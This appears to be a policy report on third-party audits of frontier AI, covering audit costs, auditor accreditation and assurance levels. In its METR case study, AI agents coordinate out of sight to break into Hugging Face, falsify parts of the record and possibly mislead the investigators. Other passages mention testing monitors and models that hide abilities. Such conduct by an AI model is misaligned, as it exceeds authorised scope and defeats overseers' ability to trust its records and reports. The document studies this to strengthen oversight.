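# Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Models: What They Cost, Who Coordinates Them and What Accreditation Would Require

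## What a third-party audit of an AI model is and where its costs fall

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI model, an outside body uses nonpublic information to check a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Illinois law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. These audits have mostly been voluntary. Developers invited outsiders in on privately negotiated terms and did not have to invite them again.

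Illinois will require the largest AI developers to buy an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary of the statute by the law firm Skadden. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one creating a register of AI auditors and the other setting standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ them.

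The laws have arrived before there are enough qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at evaluation groups, universities and think tanks, estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models. METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told California legislators in 2025 that the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources to do the work. *AB 1405* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records this complaint and answers that many AI auditing firms already exist, largely because New York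 City began to require audits of hiring software. That is true, but a firm that can check a hiring tool for racial bias may have nobody who can judge whether a model would help someone culture a pathogen.

### Testing a model and checking a promise

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer does what a law or its own published framework requires. This may involve no contact with the model.

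Suppose a developer, Larkfield, publishes a framework promising that before each release it will test whether the new model gives serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that a named executive will read the result. After a release, the compliance auditor asks for records to check whether the test happened before the release, whether staff ran it on the version that customers received, whether the executive saw the score, and who could have stopped the release if the score had been too high. She needs logs, documents and interviews, plus enough technical knowledge to tell whether the tested model and the released one are the same. The evaluator needs access to the model. He asks it his own questions, tries to get round its refusals, compares its answers with what a competent person could find unaided, and reports how much help it gave.

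A compliance audit and an evaluation of the model itself can reach opposite verdicts and both be right. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, tests its model with a quiz about pathogens. Staff run the test on time, the model scores below the limit, and the executive signs off, so Larkfield passes its compliance audit. The evaluator may still find that the model, despite its low quiz score, is very good at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Conversely, if Larkfield forgets to test a model too weak to endanger the public, it fails the compliance audit even though the model is safe.

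The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways an outsider could address this problem. In a methodology review, the outsider judges whether the test's design supports the claim the developer bases on it, without running anything. In replication, the outsider reruns the developer's test. In what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, the outsider uses a different method. A legislator who writes "audit" into a bill could mean any of these, and they cost very different amounts.

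Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover both compliance and evaluation, so Larkfield's auditor would confirm that the company kept its promise and also judge whether the promise was a good one. They use "evaluation" more broadly than most people do, to include the study of organizations as well as models. The Illinois mandate is nearer the compliance end. So is the popular comparison with accountants, which the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, makes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The comparison fits the person reading Larkfield's records fairly well but fits the evaluator badly, because an accountant can look up how to value a warehouse, while an evaluator often has to invent the test.

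Compliance audits and evaluations both have known weaknesses. A compliance audit checks only what the underlying rule covers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, gives the example of New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that, after years of research, it is still notoriously hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its designers intend. Developers also change their systems constantly, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For that reason, CDT (2025) recommended that auditors disclose exactly which version they examined.

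### Registration, designation, licensing and accreditation

Few buyers of audits can judge whether an auditor is competent. A government or professional body can help by controlling, with varying strictness, who may use the title "auditor" or who may do the work.

| Step | What the auditor has to do | What a buyer of audits learns |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Supply information and pay a fee, with no examination of skill | Who the auditor is, what work it claims to do, and where to send a complaint |
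| Designation | Satisfy a government that it meets published criteria of competence and independence | Officials compared this auditor with the criteria and accepted it |
| Licensing | Obtain a permit without which the work is unlawful | The auditor may legally do the work and has a permit to lose |
| Accreditation | Satisfy a body that itself answers to a standard, for a defined kind of work, and do so again at intervals | Which kind of work the auditor is competent to do, and that somebody has checked recently |

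The order is approximate. Licensing has the most legal force, while accreditation involves the closest examination of auditors' skill, and a legislature can combine them by requiring accreditation for a license. A license with lax requirements could well be worth less to a buyer than a voluntary accreditation with strict ones. California has chosen registration and designation, while a federal draft bill would license auditors.

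Registration by itself proves very little. The first version of California's register bill let each auditor decide which qualifications to mention. Accreditation is at the other end of the four steps, and people in the trade have begun to press for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, responded to the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies by asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" She has a commercial interest, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, but the question is fair. Accreditation is the only one of the four steps whose definition answers it, since the accreditor must also meet a standard.

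Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several tiers and with specialties such as biosecurity, information security and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). People without the credential could do limited technical work under an accredited lead. In Europe, a think tank called interface has urged the EU's AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme for evaluators, alongside public grants to build the market.

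The main argument against starting at the strict end is that an accreditor needs a written standard and enough people to assess against it, and both are scarce. If a state set very strict requirements tomorrow, it might find almost nobody able to meet them. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that demand for more audits than the field can deliver would encourage auditors to cut corners, and they suggest training academic researchers to widen the pool. I don't expect that to be quick, because a graduate student who can run a good experiment still has to learn how to question a company.

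### Five costs

The auditor's invoice shows only part of what an audit costs. There are five separate costs, and different people bear them.

The most visible cost is the auditor's staff. Developers pay for some of it through fees, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. One audit can require experts in model testing, security and corporate governance, as well as a biologist or a specialist in cyberattacks, so a lead auditor will often have to subcontract. Conventional security auditing is a mature trade whose skills are easy to hire, and several leading developers already hold its established certificates. People who can test a model for deception, or judge how well a company protects its model from theft, are much rarer. Legal risk may also raise the fee. A large developer whose share price fell after an honest report could sue a small auditor, who might reasonably turn down the riskiest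 models for that reason.

Computing and access to the model also cost money. An evaluator has to run the model many times, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fully replicating a test takes substantial time and computing power. Replication may also require a nearly identical copy of the model and complete records of the original test. The developer usually covers this cost by granting free access, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 for METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that neither California's new scheme nor the EU's expert panel settles who should pay for computing. Deeper access adds security expenses, such as isolated machines or rooms where auditors can read sensitive files but not remove them.

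The developer's own staff time is the easiest cost to leave out of an estimate because no one invoices for it. Engineers have to find old logs, lawyers negotiate confidentiality terms, managers sit for interviews, and the safety team checks the draft findings for factual errors. The developer pays for all of this time, and deeper audits require more of it. Some of it comes from people who would otherwise be doing safety work.

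A fourth cost falls on the public body that admits and disciplines auditors. Its staff read applications, keep the list, hear complaints and, under stricter regimes, inspect finished audits and remove bad auditors. Taxpayers pay for this unless the law moves the cost to auditors, through fees, or to developers, through a levy (a compulsory charge on the firms under supervision). California's register bill chose fees and capped them at the reasonable cost of running the register. Accreditation costs much more than a basic register, which needs only a website and clerical staff. An accreditor needs people who can tell a good bioweapons evaluation from a poor one, and must recruit them from the same few hundred specialists whom auditors and developers are trying to hire. Brundage and colleagues favor a non-profit supervisor with government backing partly because it could pay more than a government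 salary.

Finally, somebody has to write the standards that set what counts as sufficient evidence, how much access an auditor should have and what the published report must contain. So far evaluators and developers have done much of this themselves, and presumably their funders and employers have paid for it. METR, RAND and other groups formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first, AEF-1, covers matters such as independence, access and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. The standards will need further work after the first edition, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Working without standards also costs money, since each auditor and developer then has to spend staff and lawyers' time negotiating scope and criteria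 afresh under a private contract.

### When the examined company chooses and pays

Much of the cost of an audit falls on the developer. There is a decent argument that the developer should pay rather than taxpayers, because it earns the revenue and creates the risk. The difficulty is that the developer also chooses the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote California's register bill, has pointed out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

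An auditor who finds a serious fault may lose the client, and knowing this can bias the report even if the auditor isn't corrupt. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result helps only a little, because next year's contract may still depend on it. The problem is worse for small organizations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small enough to be vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two cases from financial auditing, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

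Other professions treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a firm that audited only frontier developers and charged them all the same would need seven clients to keep each one under 15% and eleven to keep each under 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers for one auditor, let alone several competing ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors should have other lines of business. They also recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditor and developer, limits on selling consulting services to an audit client, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. These measures are sensible, but the developer would still choose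 its own auditor under all of them.

There are several ways to change who pays or who picks:

- Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, although some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies.
- A regulator or an independent fund could collect money from several developers, or from the government, and pay evaluators out of the pool.
- An industry-wide levy could do the same on a compulsory basis.
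- Large customers in fields such as health care could pay for audits of the models they rely on.
- A regulator could assign the auditor and leave the bill with the developer.
- A government could employ the examiners itself, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement over the others because, they say, there is little evidence about how such arrangements perform. One of the few studies they can cite is a field experiment on the auditors of polluting firms in India. They did, however, ask for progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

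Even an evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants still depends on the developer for access to the model, and where access is voluntary, the developer can refuse it next time. Independent funding therefore protects an evaluator much better when the law also requires the developer to give that evaluator access.

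## What one investigation used: METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages and coordinated the attack over several days. OpenAI then let outside researchers study how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the people, records and computing the work took, which allows at least a rough estimate of its cost.

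### Three people, six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but the first batch of records left important questions open, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR published its findings on August 26, four weeks after agreeing terms.

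The investigators' main material was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and its written reasoning. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that AI models read and write). The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 160 working years to read them all once.

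The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates that this used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through its developer's programming interface. That is about $300 per transcript, or $67,000 for each day on site. OpenAI supplied the credits free. TNW repeated METR's estimate in its coverage of California's bill on verification organizations.

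METR gives no figure for staff costs. If each of the three investigators cost $400,000 a year to employ and worked full-time on the inquiry for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, their time cost about $92,000. On those assumptions, using the model cost more than four times as much as staff time. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, since a developer's prices normally exceed the expense of running the computers.

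OpenAI's own investigation was much bigger. At a security conference in August, its staff said they had spent 3 million GPU hours on it, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). GPUs are the chips that run AI models. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would be $6 million, or fifteen times the value of METR's credits. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered the outsiders' questions in some depth while OpenAI's investigation was still going on.

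### What OpenAI let the investigators see and publish

METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it asked for datasets, which OpenAI assembled. For the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. OpenAI had found this larger set with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

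To check how complete this larger set was, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had pieces missing. This is a good check for auditors to use on any company that chooses which records to hand over. METR needed a third visit to get a dataset worth checking, so a fixed-price contract for two days would have produced a worse report.

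The primary model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had shut it down and cut off access to it, including for its own researchers, so METR could read what the model had done but could not question it or run new experiments on it.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what reasoning the agents gave and whether they tried to hide their actions. It excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and the quality of its planned fixes. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* described the terms as OpenAI's and said OpenAI had limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. The formal period was longer, from June 26 to July 13, but nearly every transcript METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

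OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI cut nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. METR later got better terms from Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

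### Credits from the company under investigation

METR accepted $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, the company it was examining, which should be expected to raise questions. METR says it took no payment for the work, in line with its standard policy, which permits free credits. Credits differ from a fee, which can pay salaries and keep an organization running. METR used the credits on the inquiry itself, so losing them would stop that work without putting anyone out of a job.

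But the credits determine how much an investigator can examine. At first, OpenAI limited METR's agents to reading 40 million tokens a minute. At METR's request, it raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. The transcripts averaged five million tokens each, and reading them all once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and about sixteen minutes at the last. That is a big difference when agents reread the same records many times over six days. OpenAI was generous here, but a company that disliked the early findings could have refused to raise the limit.

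METR could probably have afforded to buy the credits, since it had just raised far more than $400,000, as described below. But paying would have solved very little, because METR also needed OpenAI to switch off the filters that stop customers from using GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. The filters got in the way of analyzing records of a hack, and METR calls the permission to work without them crucial. Only OpenAI could give that permission or raise the speed limit. It would also be odd for an auditor to become a large customer of the company it was auditing. A smaller evaluator could not do the work at all without free credits.

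The pressure METR describes concerns future access more than money. In a footnote, it acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims.

### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

The investigation used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, even though it was one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 95% ran on the research model.

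METR used AI because there was far too much data to investigate by hand in the time available. Using OpenAI's model was presumably the easiest way to keep the records confidential, because with a rival's model, OpenAI would have had to let unpublished reasoning from its research model pass through a competitor's computers.

METR lists several ways the analysis might have gone wrong, the simplest being ordinary error. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two datasets. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One analysis agent described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first may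 have made the behavior sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

GPT-5.6 Sol may also have deliberately misled the investigators. METR noticed no case of this but isn't confident that it would have detected one. The worry is reasonable, because the model had just cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of scope, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more cooperation.

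The investigators checked what they could by hand, changed their instructions to the analysis agents when they found problems, and tested some results against independent data. For example, they had to reconstruct the time of each action, and they compared their method with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR admits that it had to defer substantially to them. The findings on the number of OpenAI agents and messages seem fairly reliable, because people can count those in other ways. The findings on why OpenAI's agents acted as they did deserve less confidence. Having a second developer's model read a sample of the transcripts would be an obvious improvement, though it would add computing costs and the company under investigation would have to agree.

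### How METR pays for its work

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Donors fund it. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, to pay for incident investigations and much other work. The credits for the OpenAI inquiry were worth less than 1% of that sum.

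Refusing money from developers does not settle every question about independence, because donors can have interests of their own. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR depends indirectly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos did not check the claim. Even if it is true, it would be a reason for more care about METR's reviews of Anthropic than about its inquiry at OpenAI.

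METR (2026) disclosed that, in an unrelated incident, an attacker stole its access key to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. That is half as much again as the $400,000 used in the whole Hugging Face inquiry. The developer had donated these credits too, and METR did not notice the theft at the time. An organization paying the bill would probably have noticed sooner. Similarly, an auditor who had to buy the $400,000 of credits might have managed with fewer.

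Hiring also constrains METR more than money does. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### What routine testing costs

An ordinary test of a model's abilities has a more predictable bill than an investigation. The computing cost is the number of tasks, multiplied by the attempts at each task, the tokens used per attempt and the price per token. Take a test with 200 tasks and five attempts at each, where an attempt uses two million tokens at $5 per million. Each attempt costs $10 and the whole test $10,000. (These prices are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.)

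Evaluators often also need to pay skilled people to do the same tasks, as a human baseline to compare the model with. If each of the 200 tasks takes a specialist four hours at $100 an hour, one attempt at each costs $80,000, eight times the computing bill. Evaluators can reuse the baseline for later models until the tasks become too easy and they need longer ones. Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the cost of the baseline if the hourly wage stays the same. Business Standard cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months over six years.

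The published budgets are for whole programs rather than single tests. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. The credits for six days' work on the OpenAI inquiry come to 8% of one such budget.

Staff time varies even more than computing. The table compares the inquiry with three other pieces of work inside developers. Two of them, one by METR and Redwood and the other by METR, looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor a company's agents. In the third, Apollo Research studied whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The final column assumes five-day weeks.

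| Work | People | Time | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI, time on site | 3 | 6 days | 18 |
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 30 |
| Apollo's study at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | about 520 |

At $400,000 a year per person, Apollo's team would cost $800,000 before it ran a model, twice the value of METR's credits, so computing is not always the largest expense. It was the largest in the Hugging Face inquiry because three people had an enormous quantity of text to get through in a few days.

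### Free access under the EU's Code of Practice

OpenAI gave METR its credits by choice. In Europe, developers can make a standing commitment to free access by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators adequate free access to their most capable models on the market. This access includes the models' written reasoning, where it exists, and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish the criteria they use. The commitment does not apply if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.

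This would have helped METR with only part of its inquiry. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so free access to it, and to a version with fewer restrictions, is the kind of help the Code is meant to provide. But the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market, and free access doesn't cover the salaries of the people who use a model. The word "adequate" also leaves plenty of room for dispute, since a developer might rightly consider $10,000 of credits adequate for a routine test, while an incident like this one needs forty times as much.

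### From one incident to a yearly audit

A yearly compliance audit would rarely require reading 1,300 very long transcripts, because the auditor could take a sample. At METR's average of about $300 per transcript, a sample of 50 would cost about $15,000. A sample is more likely to miss rare problems. METR found evidence that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of its transcripts, and a random sample of 50 would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those. But only one agent set up the main message board, and a sample of that size would miss its transcript about 96% of the time. The price of an audit therefore depends heavily on whether the law requires the auditor to find common failures or rare ones.

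METR charged no fee for the inquiry, so it doesn't establish a market price. The $400,000 also excludes insurance, legal advice and the cost of keeping qualified staff between assignments, all of which a commercial auditor would have to recover from its clients. A full investigation could cost more. It would involve tracing the behavior back to training and checking whether the planned fixes would work, which METR had acknowledged in July could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

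Such investigations are also hard to predict. A developer might go three years without a serious incident and then have two in a summer. An auditor on a fixed annual fee would have to either charge extra in quiet years to cover that risk or skimp on the work when incidents happen, so it would make more sense to budget for incident investigations separately from the yearly audit.

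## Levels of audit depth: the AI Assurance Levels and what each needs

Two auditors can both report that a developer's safeguards work, even if one spent three weeks testing a model from outside and the other spent a year reading internal records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell such reports apart. Auditors would state the level in every report. The levels range from AAL-1, a short check of one system, to AAL-4, continuous checks meant to catch a developer that is trying to cheat.

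An AI Assurance Level describes the audit, not the quality of the developer's safeguards or the strictness of the rules it is audited against. An audit at a very high level could find that a company's safeguards are terrible. And if Larkfield, the invented developer, promised only to think about safety before each release, an auditor could confirm with great confidence that it had kept this useless promise. The authors therefore want auditors to apply the law and the industry's best practices too.

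### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. In Larkfield's case, they might look like this:

- The public model is well controlled, but staff use a more capable internal model that nobody audited.
- Larkfield loosens a safety filter the week after the audit, so the report describes a system that no longer exists.
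- The model refuses a harmful request in a single chat but helps when someone splits the task into innocent-looking steps.
- The public service is secure, but the servers holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are not. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of Larkfield's filters.

The authors therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the same shift from auditing models to auditing organizations in *Scaling Laws*, an interview for Lawfare. Examining the whole company is sensible, but it makes audits much bigger, and the four levels largely indicate how much of the company an auditor has covered.

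### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Authors' cost estimate | When they thought it feasible | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | Most of what the developer says |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | That the parts sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
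| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

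At AAL-1, one evaluation organization or a small team examines a particular system. The auditors query several versions of the model through its programming interface, read its written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They also get an organization chart, a few internal documents and signed statements about matters such as training. They could discover that a model writes working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policy. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The paper that defines the levels acknowledges that some professions would not call this an audit, but includes it because it is better than a company's assessment of itself.

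AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computers. They also read the full safety case, the company's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose a company that was careless or published only its most flattering test results, but probably not one determined to commit fraud.

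An AAL-2 team needs a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report, with subcontractors for subjects such as biosecurity. The paper also specifies that accredited organizations do the work, while calling for someone to create an accreditation program. By that definition, AAL-2 could not begin until the program existed, yet the paper's timetable mentions only better protection for company secrets and more standardized methods.

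At AAL-3, several accredited auditors can examine anything in the company, including the model's weights, its training data and internal messages about safety. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and a certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. An oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, so an audit the developer buys, as Illinois will require, can't be higher than AAL-2, however much the developer lets the auditor see.

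AAL-4 auditors assume that a rich and determined company will use every opportunity to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams work without relying on one another, make unannounced visits to data centers and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. AAL-4 is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and governments are expected to take part because some auditors would need security clearances.

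The paper describes its cost figures as loose and very uncertain. It gives no headcount for any level and does not divide the totals into staff, computing and other expenses. The bottom of the AAL-1 range looks low for any audit with a lot of material to read, since METR's inquiry at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing credits, not counting staff time. The AAL-4 figure also looks low. At an assumed $400,000 a year for each specialist, $5 million would pay for about twelve people, which seems far too few for several separate teams, constant monitoring and hardware inspections.

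### Why AAL-1 for everyone and AAL-2 for the leaders

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They define frontier AI by ability rather than computing power, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

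The paper argues that an audit's depth should match the harm a mistaken audit could do. The newest and most capable systems are the least understood, so an error about them is likely to matter more. A requirement that suits a leading company could also stop a small startup from launching a product. The paper also judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible as of January 2026, so recommending either as a requirement would have been pointless. It leaves open which level should apply after that until pilot audits provide evidence.

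Their survey of audit practice in December 2025 shows why even AAL-2 was ambitious. Most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. Those with special access usually had a few weeks, and often only days. Some lost time to low usage limits, or found that the developer had changed the model during the test, which invalidated earlier results. Among the non-profit pilots with deeper access, the survey found only one staff interview. It found no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of a Chinese system before release.

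The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits, so the best work in the field had only just reached the lowest level. METR's later inquiry at OpenAI used internal records of the kind the paper associates with deeper audits, but it covered only one incident.

### One developer at two levels

Larkfield, for example, has promised to test before release whether each new model gives help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor runs her own tests on the released model and finds that it gives little help. She reads the policy, interviews the head of safety and accepts a signed statement that Larkfield ran its test on time.

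An AAL-2 auditor reads the test logs and discovers that staff tested a version from three weeks before the release, and that later training had made the model better at correcting failed laboratory procedures. The signed statement was true, but Larkfield had tested the wrong version. Neither auditor would be likely to find a second model that Larkfield had hidden.

The tasks and kinds of access in the table follow Brundage and colleagues, but every number is an assumption. One person-week is one auditor working for one week.

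| Work | Extra access at AAL-2 | Person-weeks at AAL-1 | Person-weeks at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities | None | 12 | 12 |
| Attempts to get round safeguards | Power to remove and examine every safeguard | 8 | 24 |
| Repeating some of Larkfield's tests | Training and testing logs | 0 | 12 |
| Checking whether the model hides its abilities | Part of the model's internal workings | 0 | 12 |
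| Confirming that customers get the audited model | Technical data on the released system | 0 | 4 |
| Reading documents | Full safety case, release decisions, past incidents and computing records | 2 | 16 |
| Interviews | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams | 2 | 8 |
| Planning, coordination and the report | None | 6 | 20 |
| Total | | 30 | 108 |

Five people could do the AAL-1 work in six weeks, while AAL-2 would take seven people nearly four months. If each auditor costs $400,000 a year, or about $7,700 a week, labor comes to $231,000 at AAL-1 and $831,000 at AAL-2. Adding an assumed $100,000 and $300,000 for computing brings the totals to about $331,000 and $1.13 million. Both totals fit the paper's estimates, but this is weak support because the inputs are guesses.

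Larkfield's own employees would also spend time on the audit. If they worked one week for every three weeks the auditors worked, at the same weekly cost, that would add about $77,000 at AAL-1 and $277,000 at AAL-2.

Attempts to get round safeguards add the most labor, followed by planning and reading documents. A state that wanted to pay for only part of AAL-2 might do well to start with the logs and release decisions. In this example, 16 person-weeks of reading costs about $123,000 and is how the auditor finds that Larkfield tested the wrong version.

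### Finding enough auditors

One objection is that there aren't enough experts, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the companies under audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage replied that no one person needs every skill. He proposed "dream teams" that combine people from an accounting or other audit firm, a computer security testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university.

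The small number of frontier developers strengthens this reply. If ten of them each had one AAL-2 audit a year on the assumptions above, the work would take 1,080 person-weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 23 full-time auditors, out of a field of a few hundred. The estimate leaves out models released during the year, and each important release could require more work. The shortage would also be worse in some subjects, such as biosecurity.

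Brundage and colleagues want to increase the supply of auditors. The basic tier of their proposed accreditation would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Organizations could qualify through their accredited staff and quality-control systems. Law firms, accountants and security testers could enter the market as lead auditors or subcontractors.

The paper cites consumer product testing as a somewhat encouraging precedent, because demand eventually produced a large industry of laboratories. A few big laboratories dominate, but new specialist firms still appear each year. However, those laboratories developed their methods over decades, whereas Illinois's mandate starts in 2028.

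New firms may also stay away because they fear lawsuits. A proposed "safe harbor" would legally protect auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would also stop a developer from suspending an auditor's account for testing its safeguards. The protection would be conditional, because if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable, victims of a harmful model might have nobody to sue. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a legislature.

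The authors want funders to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on how many audits the field can handle and how good those audits are, so that the law doesn't require more audits than the field can do well. The reports would cost little compared with the audits and would help a legislature choose when the requirement should start.

### Giving developers a reason to buy

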